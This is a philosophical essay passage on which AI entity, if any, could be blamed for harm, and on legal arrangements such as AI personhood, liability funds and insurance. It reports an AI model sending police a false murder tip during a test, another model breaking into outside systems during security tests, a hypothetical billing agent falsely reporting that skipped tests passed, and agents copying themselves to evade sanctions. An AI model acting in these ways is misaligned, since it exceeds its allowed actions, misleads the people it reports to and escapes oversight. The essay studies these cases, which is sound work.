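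The last function, managing relationships, comes from T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means recognising that she has damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes to her accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine a household that relies on an AI system to plan the work of its staff. The system starts to put bargain-hunting ahead of the staff plan, which leads to quarrels and unfair dismissals, so the household stops relying on it and orders another. They compare this with a real case in which a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a football stadium and injured two spectators. They think a donor could appropriately have responded by sending Greenpeace critical emails or giving it less money for a while.

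This is probably the easiest function to extend, because people need to withdraw trust from systems that let them down. It may extend too easily, since people also stop relying on a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the household is responding to the system's priorities and not just to a malfunction, and the distinction matters in practice. If the billing agent skipped tests because a server crashed, the company should fix the server. If it skipped them because it gave more weight to finishing on time, the company has reason to distrust its other reports as well. But the company can draw that conclusion even if it considers the agent a mere tool.

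Altehenger and Menges claim only a pro tanto reason to blame machines because they accept that other considerations can outweigh these benefits, as when blaming a machine draws attention away from a guilty designer or company. They do think that a lack of blameworthiness is a weaker objection to blaming a machine than to blaming a person. We avoid blaming innocent people largely because blame hurts them unfairly, and that reason doesn't apply to a machine if blame can't hurt it.

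This is where they disagree most sharply with Jefferson, who thinks that blaming those who aren't responsible doesn't benefit other people's moral agency. The robot waiter is a good case for testing her claim. Researchers could have one group of diners watch someone scold the robot and another watch someone complain to the manager. They could later see which group is more likely to speak up when a human waiter does what the robot did. If both groups were equally likely to speak up, scolding the robot would have given the bystanders no benefit beyond that of complaining to the manager.

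## Settling which entity would be responsible

Even a sound reason for blaming language models wouldn't settle which entity to blame. A diner who scolds a robot waiter can point to it, but someone who wants to blame a language model has no such obvious target.

This problem rarely comes up with people. When Mara walks into the manager's office on Monday, she has the same body that signed the report on Friday, and her brain holds the memory of signing it and the habits that led her to skip the test. Next week she will go out in that same body to inspect more valves. So the manager never has to choose between the Mara who skipped the test, the Mara who can understand why he is angry, and the Mara he hopes to change.

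Shanahan (2025) notes that entities built like language models don't perceive and act through a body confined to one place. He adds that people have little difficulty imagining minds without bodies. But we normally count minds by counting bodies, so it is hard to say how many minds a language model would have, if it had any. Counting computers doesn't help either. According to the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, people once imagined AI as a single self-contained machine, but today's models run on hardware spread across the cloud. Chat windows make this easy to miss. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that they look like the apps people use to message their friends, which encourages users to think of the system as they would a human conversation partner.

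### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" in an automated test. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

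The model reached a page about a murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the site gave no description of the killer. The tip also included a request for the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

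The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police say Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told them on 7 October. They called the delay "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access for all internal testing.

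Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's view that Claude was apparently just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The empty contact fields fit that explanation. If the explanation is right, the model was like a trainee who practises on a real form and then presses "send", which is careless but isn't quite lying. Even if sending the tip deserved at least as much blame as we would give the trainee, we would still need to identify an entity to receive that blame.

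### Duffy's case for the instance

Duffy leans towards holding the instance that made the choice responsible, though he isn't confident. He reasons that a model's identity is loose and can vary between instances, and that it has little or no memory from one conversation to the next. He compares instances to versions of himself under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch of reality, with its own copy of everyone involved. He thinks it would be wrong to hold him accountable for what a copy of him did in a branch that split off long ago, but that responsibility does carry over between very similar branches.

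Whether responsibility carries over seems to depend on when the split happens. Suppose Mara's world splits just after she signs the false report. Both Maras signed it and remember doing so, so the manager in each branch can fairly reprimand the one in front of him. Suppose instead that the split comes just before she signs, and one Mara signs while the other goes back to test the valve. They were exactly alike a second earlier, but only the one who signed has a false report to answer for. If the other heard about her double, she might learn something uncomfortable about her own character.

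Both kinds of split can easily happen to a model. If software copies the billing agent's context after it files its false report, two instances continue with equal claims to have written it. Any instances sent to other web pages in Anthropic's test are more like the honest Mara, because they separated from the Philadelphia instance before the tip. They had the same weights as that instance and probably much the same instructions, so they may be similar enough to share the responsibility by Duffy's standard. His comparison therefore supports blaming just the instance that acted only if doing the act matters more than closely resembling whatever did it.

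Developers can also rerun a model in the same situation many times, which nobody can do with Mara. Suppose Anthropic reloads the murder page 100 times with the same instructions, and the model sends a false tip in two runs. Those two runs differ from the other 98 only in which tokens the software randomly picked. A critic of Duffy could say that blaming the instance means blaming it for a random draw, and that the real fault is the weights' 2% tendency to produce a false tip. Duffy could reply that the two Maras also differed only by a chance event, and we would still blame only the one who signed. People who think luck can't affect how much blame someone deserves won't accept this reply, because they would judge both Maras alike.

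Replays of real incidents provide some evidence about such tendencies. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed earlier incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each incident involved a single instance. Claude Mythos 5 attacked again even after the researchers had changed one transcript to give stronger signs that its surroundings were real, though it was readier to admit that it might do real harm. This suggests that the original attack was not due only to chance in one instance.

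### What people talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers starts from a different question than Duffy but reaches a similar answer. He argues that users are talking to a "thread", a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

His reasons for rejecting those two are easy to see. A model may be helping Anna with her tax return while it is arguing with Ben about football, and neither conversation affects the other. One machine may be serving both, and the next reply Anna gets may come from a different machine. Chalmers has compared this to an online shopping cart, which runs on computers around the world although the shopper has just one cart.

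Chalmers calls these virtual entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning roughly that we can interpret what they do as acting on beliefs and desires, whether or not they have any. That might be enough for someone who would call a self-driving taxi ruthless, but not for someone who thinks deserving blame requires felt experience. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. If experience matters, we can't determine whether an entity could deserve blame just by knowing where a conversation's memory is stored.

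A thread is nearly the same as an instance, but they differ when a user switches models halfway through a chat, because the memory of the conversation continues while different weights produce the replies. They may also differ when someone reopens an old conversation. Anthropic evidently kept a record of the Philadelphia run, since it could quote the tip. If the record is complete, the company could load it in October and ask the model why it sent the form. On Chalmers's view, this would plausibly be the same entity, even on a new machine. But the company could also load the record twenty times at once. Each copy could apologise for the tip, but none would remember apologising after the company closed them all.

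### The character as the thing that acts

Some recent philosophical work goes further and treats the character in the conversation as the thing that has a mind. Applied to responsibility, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can predict how a conversation will go by treating the replies as coming from a character with beliefs and aims.
2. If such predictions work well enough, the character exists and has those beliefs and aims.
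3. The character belongs to the conversation, so several instances can take turns producing it.
4. So the character is what acts, and is the candidate for blame.

Keshet would reject the second step, since he thinks useful predictions don't give a system beliefs of its own. Others think that a chatbot's words mean something only within a game of make-believe. On their view, blaming Claude would be like booing a pantomime villain. A defender can reply that a scripted villain never responds to what individual audience members say, whereas a persona responds to each user. An agent's persona can also send real forms to police departments. Those who hold the make-believe view can answer that whoever set up the game is to blame for that.

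The Philadelphia tip is an awkward case for this argument because its words came from an invented passer-by, and if characters act, the passer-by could be the one who sent it. Claude probably sent it while writing as someone else, as a novelist does. Treating the run as Claude carrying out a task helps to predict everything from choosing the task to filling in the form, while treating the passer-by as the sender helps to predict only the tip's three sentences.

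It is also unclear how much the name "Claude" covers. If Claude is a character that exists only in one conversation, it ended with the run, and another conversation has a new character with the same name. If Claude is the general character that Anthropic trains into its models, it also covers models that were not involved in the tip. Anthropic's report uses the name for Haiku 4.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which have different weights and misbehaved in different ways.

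### Weights and memory

The weights are the natural candidate for someone who cares about lasting tendencies, because every instance of Haiku 4.5 uses them and a flaw in them can show up in any conversation. But the weights are a file, and they can't fill in a form until someone runs them. They are more like Mara's character than like Mara herself. We may blame Mara because she acted from a careless character, but we blame her rather than her character.

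After the false tip, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) had introduced Haiku 4.5 nine months before the tip, in October 2025. If the new training goes into later models, it may prevent another false tip without changing the weights that produced this one.

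An agent with its own memory looks like a more promising candidate. Suppose the Philadelphia run had belonged to an agent that kept notes on every page it visited. If someone had told it in October what was wrong with the tip, it could have found its entry for 18 July and saved a note about what to do the next time it came to a police form.

But people can change such an agent's weights and its notes separately. Imagine two companies whose billing agents skipped tests in March:

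- The first company keeps the notes but switches to a new model that never skips tests. In April the agent reads its notes and says, "I skipped them," although the tendency to skip tests is gone.
- The second company keeps the model but deletes the notes. In April the agent knows nothing about March and is just as likely to skip tests again.

A client who wants an admission can get one only from the first agent, but a client who wants the skipping to stop should worry about the second. Only the first agent is still responsible for March if an agent is identified by its memory, and only the second is if an agent is identified by its weights. A person can also reform or forget what she did, but nobody can give Mara a different character overnight and leave her to learn what she did from her diary.

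### The company and the user

The Philadelphia police said an AI system had presented false information as though it came from a person. But they directed their demands at companies, telling Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and technology firms in general to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

An agent doing example tasks on random web pages will sooner or later reach a form whose submissions matter to somebody, so Anthropic could have foreseen the problem and forbidden all submissions. Anthropic also took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. It is responsible for these failings whatever we decide about the model's responsibility.

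But Anthropic's failings are different from inventing a witness, which nobody there asked the model to do. If someone ought to be to blame for the invention, this may be a small responsibility gap, a case where a machine does harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. The gap hardly matters here, because the tip went to spam and Anthropic's failings account for everything the police complained about. It would matter more if a developer had taken all reasonable care and detectives had wasted a month on the tip.

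Anthropic was running its own model, so no outside user took part. If a user had asked Claude to send a false tip to get a neighbour into trouble, the user would be the obvious person to blame, whether or not Claude also deserved some blame for agreeing.

### Three questions for each candidate

The table shows whether each candidate sent the tip, could understand blame for it, and could be changed by a response now. "Understand" here means to follow the complaint and reason about it, since people still dispute whether models understand anything in a deeper sense.

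| Candidate | Did it do the act? | Could it understand blame for it? | Would a response reach it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of Haiku 4.5 | Not by themselves, but they supplied the tendency | Only through an instance, which would know of the tip secondhand | Yes, if Anthropic retrained them |
| The instance | Yes | Probably, while it was running | Only if someone reopened the record, and the effect would end with that conversation |
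| The persona, Claude | Yes, if characters can act | Yes, but in a new conversation it would know of the tip secondhand | Partly, through instructions or the training of later models |
| An agent with memory (imaginary here) | Yes, if the run was part of its work | Yes, with its own notes to consult | Yes, as long as it keeps the notes |
| Anthropic | No, but it set up and ran the test | Yes, through its staff | Yes, and it changed its procedures |

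The instance has the best claim to have done the act because it was the run that filled in the form. But that run is over, so the instance is hard to reach. The weights and the general persona last longer because many instances share them, but nearly all of those instances had nothing to do with the tip. The agent with memory comes closest to doing well on all three questions, provided that nobody swaps its model or edits its notes. Anthropic does well on the last two questions, but it can properly be held responsible only for its own conduct.

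Which weakness matters most depends on why we want to blame anything. Basic desert applies to whatever knowingly did wrong, which points to the instance. Someone who thinks the instance met all the conditions for desert would then have some reason to reopen the transcript in October just to reproach it, even if nobody would ever hear of it and the company deleted the conversation a minute later. Many people will find that absurd, perhaps because they doubt that the instance was the kind of thing that can deserve blame, or because they doubt basic desert itself. For someone who only wants to prevent false tips, it matters less which entity sent this one. He should look for whatever he can change most effectively, which in this case was Anthropic's testing process.

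### Amnesia, divided memories and companies with new staff

People can be hard to match to their past acts too. Suppose Mara hits her head on Sunday and forgets all of Friday. John Locke, who thought being the same person depends on consciousness of one's past, would have trouble blaming her. Most of us would still expect her to apologise once she saw her signature on the report. A new instance of Haiku 4.5 is in a similar position when someone shows it the tip, because it has the same tendencies as the earlier instance but no memory of the act.

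But Mara lost a memory, whereas the new instance never had it. There is also only one Mara, but a model has many instances. If a new instance inherits the blame, so does every other instance, including those that were helping children with homework when the tip went out.

Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which an operation separates office workers' memories of work from their memories of home. If a worker steals something at the office, the person who goes home that evening knows nothing about it. This resembles the case of two instances of a model, because one brain supports two separate streams of memory. But the work self and the home self share a body, so imprisoning one imprisons the other. Anthropic can close one instance without affecting the rest, but this would not prevent another false tip. Retraining might prevent one, but it would change every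 later instance that used the new weights.

Companies survive a complete change of staff. If a court fined the water company ten years after the flood, few people would object that everyone who had worked with Mara was gone. The company would still have its bank accounts, contracts and records. A model can look similar, because its instances start and stop while the weights stay the same.

The comparison fails because a company's staff can make commitments that bind the company. A director can promise better inspections and order them, and the promise still binds the next director. An instance of Haiku 4.5 that promises never to send the police another form can't stop other instances from sending one. Anthropic can stop them, so Anthropic is more like the company in this comparison than the model is. People could give AI agents something like a company's continuity, for instance by registering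 them under lasting identities. That would settle who has to answer for future false tips, but not who was responsible for this one.

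## Asking what we would set up if there were no convention to extend

Imagine a country that has courts, insurance and AI agents, but where nobody has ever blamed anybody. A software company there has an agent test its billing program. The agent skips half the tests but reports that they all passed, and a hospital that uses the program overcharges 3,000 patients. The citizens can't reason that a person who did this would be to blame, because they have no concept of blame, so they have to start from what they want.

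They would presumably want less harm in future, repair for the people already harmed, and the truth about what happened, since nobody can fix a fault they have misdescribed. They would also want fair treatment for anyone who can be wronged, including the patients, an engineer the company might scapegoat, and the agent itself if it has interests. None of these aims assumes that anyone deserves blame. The aims can conflict. For example, the threat of enormous damages makes a company careful but also gives it a reason to destroy the logs.

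### Four arrangements

The company could correct the model by retraining it, stopping it from approving its own tests, or having another program compare its reports with the logs. Such corrections act directly on the cause when people can find it, but OpenAI couldn't find the cause of GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. The patients would receive no compensation from these corrections, and the company would decide whether to make them.

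The citizens could also require developers and users to keep logs, report failures and compensate victims. The patients would then have someone to seek compensation from, and the company would have a reason to make the correction. Making a company pay even when it took every care is harsh, but the company can buy insurance and include the cost in its prices.

A less familiar arrangement gives the agent its own money, which a court can take, and a registration that a court can suspend. The citizens could also invent moral blame and apply it to the agent, telling it and one another that it did wrong.

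| Arrangement | Less harm | Repair | Truth | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the model | Strong if people can find the cause | None | Good if the company investigates, but it may keep the findings private | Little risk, unless retraining can wrong the model |
| Duties on developers and users | Strong if they bear most of the loss | Strong while they can pay | Good if the law requires logs, weaker if every admission is expensive | Sometimes hard on a careful company |
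| Sanctions on an agent with assets | Depends on whether the agent protects its money | Only up to what it holds | Registration shows which agent acted, but not why | Victims lose if the fund is small, and the agent may lose if it has interests |
| Moral blame of the model | Unproven | Acknowledgement at most | May prompt people to ask why, or to stop asking | May accuse something that isn't at fault |

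The citizens can choose more than one. Correction and duties on companies work well together, so it is harder to say what the other two would add.

### Suing the ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue for letting courts sanction some AI agents directly. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because doing so is useful, rather than asking whether an AI really is a person. They think the community can confer some of these without the others. Property already works this way, since a tenant can farm a field that he isn't allowed to sell. An agent could likewise have a duty to pay for damage without having a vote, and could sign contracts without anyone settling whether it is conscious.

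Their main precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets claimants sue the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owners don't appear and pay, sell it or its cargo.

Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some agents will do harm when nobody can find a person or company behind them. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could go on running for years after its owner dies.
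2. Victims and courts then need something they can identify and sanction.
3. The agent is still there.
4. So the law should give such agents a registered identity and enforceable duties, and let courts seize their money or "arrest" their software.

A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or company responsible for it. Leibo and colleagues reply that owners die or hide, and that an owner who can be found may escape responsibility by saying he couldn't foresee what the agent did. A legislature can abolish that excuse. Dead and hidden owners are a more serious problem, because the rule doesn't work when the owner can't be reached.

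But the ship is an odd model for an agent without an owner, because arresting a ship puts pressure on the people who want it back. Seizing the agent's money would still compensate victims, and might stop the agent if it can no longer pay for servers. It would deter the agent only if the agent acts to keep its money. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein that sanctions can deter AIs with property because they have something to lose. Whether sanctions would deter a given model depends on its training. Researchers could give copies of one agent accounts of different sizes, tell them what a court would seize, and see whether the copies with more to lose take fewer risks.

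The citizens might also prefer to shut down a dangerous agent that has no owner. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that sorts AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals. An ordinary chatbot with a known owner is like a Pomeranian, and a system that steers cars is like a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner to pay for its bites. Low-risk systems without owners are like foxes. Dangerous ones are like wolves, which medieval England tried to eliminate rather than hold liable.

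Leibo and colleagues describe a case that this wouldn't suit. Many firms might come to trust one agent to settle their disputes, and its owner might then die. Switching the agent off would do damage, but leaving it alone would be risky because it or the world around it could change. They think a guardian won't solve this, since guardians can disappear too. But a court can appoint a new guardian, as it does for a child, so even this agent needn't answer for itself unless nobody is willing to become its guardian.

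### Assets, insurance and copies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. An entity is fit if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. Assets, guarantees or insurance may have to back the arrangement so that somebody can pay. Where it is unrealistic to build a system that meets these conditions, List suggests holding the owners or operators strictly liable.

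He takes companies as his model, since we already hold a company responsible for sloppy procedures when no single employee did much wrong. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for the comparison to hold. The licensing scheme could still work if they are right, because an insurer can cover an agent whichever theory of its agency is correct.

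Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the fund's value capped the owners' liability. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version that requires AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. If the law also keeps the Roman cap, victims bear any losses the fund can't cover. Claudio Zucca's paper on AI personhood, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that owners can create AI entities for almost nothing and divide their business among many of them. In a made-up example, a company replaces one agent that has a $500,000 fund with ten that have $50,000 each. If one of them does $400,000 of damage, its victims now collect $50,000 instead of the full amount.

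Zucca's other worry is that many agents run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.4% chance per year of doing $100,000 of damage, and a shared fund holds $1 million, enough for ten claims. If the agents fail independently, about four will fail in an average year, and the fund will be enough in about 99.7% of years. If one defect makes them all fail together, there is a 0.4% chance per year of $100 million in damage, and each victim will get one cent per dollar. The fund is still enough in 99.6% of years. Insurance regulation uses a standard of solvency in 99.5% of years, and a regulator who required only that would approve the fund in both cases. Under that rule, the developer would gain nothing from finding the shared defect. Zucca would add up liability across entities under common control and make developers pay for defects in their models.

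An agent may also avoid a sanction by copying itself and registering the copy under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to "phoenix" companies, which people set up to escape an old company's debts. Their proposed remedies include permanent records of which agent created which, and deposits that an agent loses if it breaks the rules.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI personhood and expect such evasion on a large scale. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports their scenario, in which thousands of software-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group moves that company's assets to the others and creates new companies. Managers of an ordinary company have to consider prison as well as fines, while software only has to compare the fine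 with the profit. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human, so their rule could produce many well-paid figureheads.

### Whether conferred responsibility is moral responsibility

If the citizens register the billing agent and a court empties its account, they have made it liable. It is less clear that they have made it responsible in the way Mara is responsible for her false report.

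List says that wanting someone to hold responsible doesn't make an entity responsible. The entity must first have the right capacities. A hurricane may do damage for which no human is responsible, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He also distinguishes legal personhood, which a state can grant for its own purposes, from moral personhood, which belongs to beings that matter in themselves.

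Leibo and colleagues think this distinction is left over from a search for essences that we should give up. In their view, a community confers moral personhood just as it confers legal personhood, but through informal habits rather than statutes. They see calling an AI a person as an emphatic political claim that certain obligations should take precedence, not as a description of the AI's nature.

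I don't think usefulness alone can settle whether to hold an agent responsible. Suppose we know from the logs that the agent ran every test and reported honestly, and that a technician changed the results afterwards. It might still be useful to pay the patients out of the agent's fund while the lawyers argue, and an order to pay needn't imply that the payer did wrong. But telling the agent, or the public, that it lied would be a false accusation. Leibo and colleagues could reply that a rule against false accusations is itself useful, and they would be right. Applying that rule, however, requires facts about the agent, including what it did and whether it could have recognised a reason not to. So their approach needs those facts to decide whom to accuse, even if it can decide who pays without them.

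Fairness creates a further problem. Leibo and colleagues mention that legal systems treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons in order to hold them responsible for what they did. This status gave the slaves duties but hardly any protections, which suited the people who designed it. It was wrong because the slaves could be wronged whatever status anyone had given them, whereas selling a ship doesn't wrong the ship. If an agent has interests, its designers can't settle what it is owed by choosing whichever bundle of rights and duties is convenient.

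*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) says that states create corporate persons and may dissolve them by law, whereas they merely recognise the basic rights of natural persons. AI agents that hold assets would be in the same category as corporate persons unless there were independent grounds for thinking they have claims of their own.

So conferred responsibility replaces moral responsibility with something that serves some of the same purposes, and those may well be the more useful ones for the overcharged patients.

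### Gogoshin's case against copying the human practice

Many philosophers fear that AI will leave gaps in the practice of holding people responsible. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, asks what would be lost. Gogoshin assumes that AIs can't be morally responsible and argues:

1. The practice has two main aims, which are to make people behave responsibly and to make good the harm they do.
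2. It often serves these aims badly.
3. Other methods can achieve them without blame.
4. So our inability to blame machines doesn't threaten what we ought to care about.

In support of the second step, Gogoshin says that blame can teach people to avoid blame rather than harm. Someone may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine, without thinking about pedestrians. When we blame people, we also demand apologies and repayment that they may be too poor or too troubled to provide, and then we blame them again for failing.

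The evidence for the third step includes two stories from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early factories, managers fired workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars came out with several defects each. The company later began to treat reporting a problem as a contribution and to look for the causes in the production process, and it became known for its quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and its error rate fell sharply.

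These cases are encouraging, but Toyota changed several things at once, including how much managers listened to workers, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from dropping blame. Both cases also involve errors, whereas an inspector who lies about a valve hasn't made an error of that kind, and it isn't clear that Claude Mythos 5 made one when it attacked a stranger's software project.

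Still, the lesson carries over well to the hospital's case, mostly because of the people involved. The engineers who approved the agent could lose their jobs, so reviewers who promised not to punish them would probably learn more about why nobody checked the logs. The agent won't hide its mistakes for fear of being fired, though it may learn to hide them if training penalises admitting them.

Gogoshin would put most of the effort in before anything goes wrong. The people an AI system affects should have to endorse its use, knowing what it does, how often and how badly it fails, and whether its job serves the public. The hospital's patients might have accepted an agent that tests billing software but not one that also certifies its own tests. Gogoshin leaves open exactly who counts as a stakeholder. The proposal would also need liability rules, since agreeing to a risk beforehand doesn't compensate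 people for later losses.

Gogoshin adds that we can readily reform AIs but not people. This is too hopeful, because a retrained model may misbehave again in contexts that resemble its old training. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that blaming the model wouldn't reform it any better than retraining would.

A consequentialist might ask why we should drop blame where it does some good. Gogoshin answers that other methods can produce the same good, but this is a prediction, and whether it holds could depend on the kind of agent. Gogoshin also answers that blame can't work on something we can't legitimately hold responsible. This answer is weak, because a reproach could improve a model's behaviour whether or not the model was responsible.

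### What blaming the model can cost

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr thinks that blaming AI is worse than useless, because treating it as a moral agent makes us forget that people with interests of their own built it. The more we humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can dodge responsibility.

A simple example shows why this would matter. A developer can spend $5,000 on a program that checks its agent's reports against the logs. Without the program, the agent has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm, which is an average loss of $20,000. With it, the chance falls to 1% and the average loss to $10,000. The program therefore costs $5,000 and saves $10,000 on average.

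A developer who has to pay for all the harm will buy the program, because it costs $5,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm on average. If a court or a contract assigns 60% of the harm to "the AI", the developer pays for only 40%, and the program would save it only $4,000. The developer then won't buy the program, which leaves everyone taken together $5,000 worse off on average. The same happens whenever the developer's share is below 50%.

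This can happen without anyone blaming the agent. If the developer puts $400,000 into an agent's fund and the law protects the developer from any further claims, the developer again bears 40% of a $1 million loss. According to Legal Theory Blog, Zucca concludes that developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the agents' operators can't pay, and the full harm from their defects if nobody can observe their safety work.

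It also matters who bears the other 60%. A large hospital that knew the figures would save $6,000 from the precaution, so it could offer the developer $2,000 towards the program, which would leave both better off. But three thousand patients who have never heard of the agent couldn't make that offer.

One reply to Wasserziehr is that moral blame need not reduce anyone's share of legal liability. Unlike damages, blame isn't a sum that a court may divide. If Mara's manager told her to fake the test, her agreeing doesn't make him less to blame. A judge could find that the agent lied and still order the company to pay everything. List makes a similar point about legal personhood, which doesn't excuse a company's directors and wouldn't excuse an AI's makers. The legal scholar Waltermann calls it a misconception that others could hide behind an AI if the law held it responsible. In Kneer and Christen's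 experiment, people held an AI pilot partly responsible, but they blamed a general who sent an AI pilot more than one who sent a human pilot.

I think the reply shows that blaming a model need not let its maker off. But it still could, because courts aren't the only source of pressure on companies. Suppose most of the patients never sue, so damages cost the developer only $400,000, but angry customers would cost it another $600,000 by leaving. If the developer persuades those customers that the fault lay with this one agent, which has now been dealt with, they may stay. If they do, the developer is back to bearing $400,000 and no longer has a reason to buy the program, even though the court hasn't changed the developer's share of the damages.

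### Where the law now places the duty

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it. No AI system has legal personhood so far, and Markovic reports that at least four American states prohibit it.

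California has gone further. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame "any other person or entity". If a state ever made AI agents legal persons, a defendant might argue that its own agent was such an entity, and could then blame the AI again.

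EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. Under these rules, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The overcharged patients would therefore need some other claim. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, according to *Beyond Personhood* (2025). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

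Some governments are considering moving in the other direction. Markovic reports that a draft Delaware bill to let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee, and that Argentina's president proposed a category of non-human corporation in June. The bans on AI personhood might not apply to such companies, since a company run by software could still be an ordinary legal person.

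### Where the two routes agree and where they part

An extension argument starts from our reasons for blaming Mara, while the citizens started from aims they could state without appealing to blame. The two approaches often lead to the same practices. Under either one, people can correct the billing agent, and the company keeps its own duties whatever anyone decides about the agent. Both also favour asking the agent why it skipped the tests before anyone deletes its context, though someone who thinks the agent is answerable wants a justification, while the citizens mainly want an account they can check against the logs.

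The forward-looking case for extending blame and the citizens' case for inventing it both also support reproaching models if reproach makes them behave better. This overlap adds little evidence, because both cases depend on the prediction that reproach improves behavior. If an experiment showed that adding reproach to a plain explanation did not improve behavior further, both cases would fail.

Someone who believes in basic desert, and is convinced that an agent meets the conditions for it, has a reason to blame that agent even if this helps nobody, but the citizens have no such reason. A retributivist can fairly complain that the citizens left desert off their list of aims, but would have to persuade them to add it without appealing to an intuition about desert that they have never had.

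The citizens may also do things to an agent that an extension argument would never support. For example, they can seize the funds of a system that understands no reasons, as a court seizes a ship, provided this wrongs no one.

The largest difference is that an extension argument assumes some reason for blaming people is sound, whereas the citizens can ask whether anyone should adopt the practice at all. If Toyota's methods got them honest reports from their inspectors, they would have little reason to start blaming their agents, and we would have some reason to reprimand Mara less.
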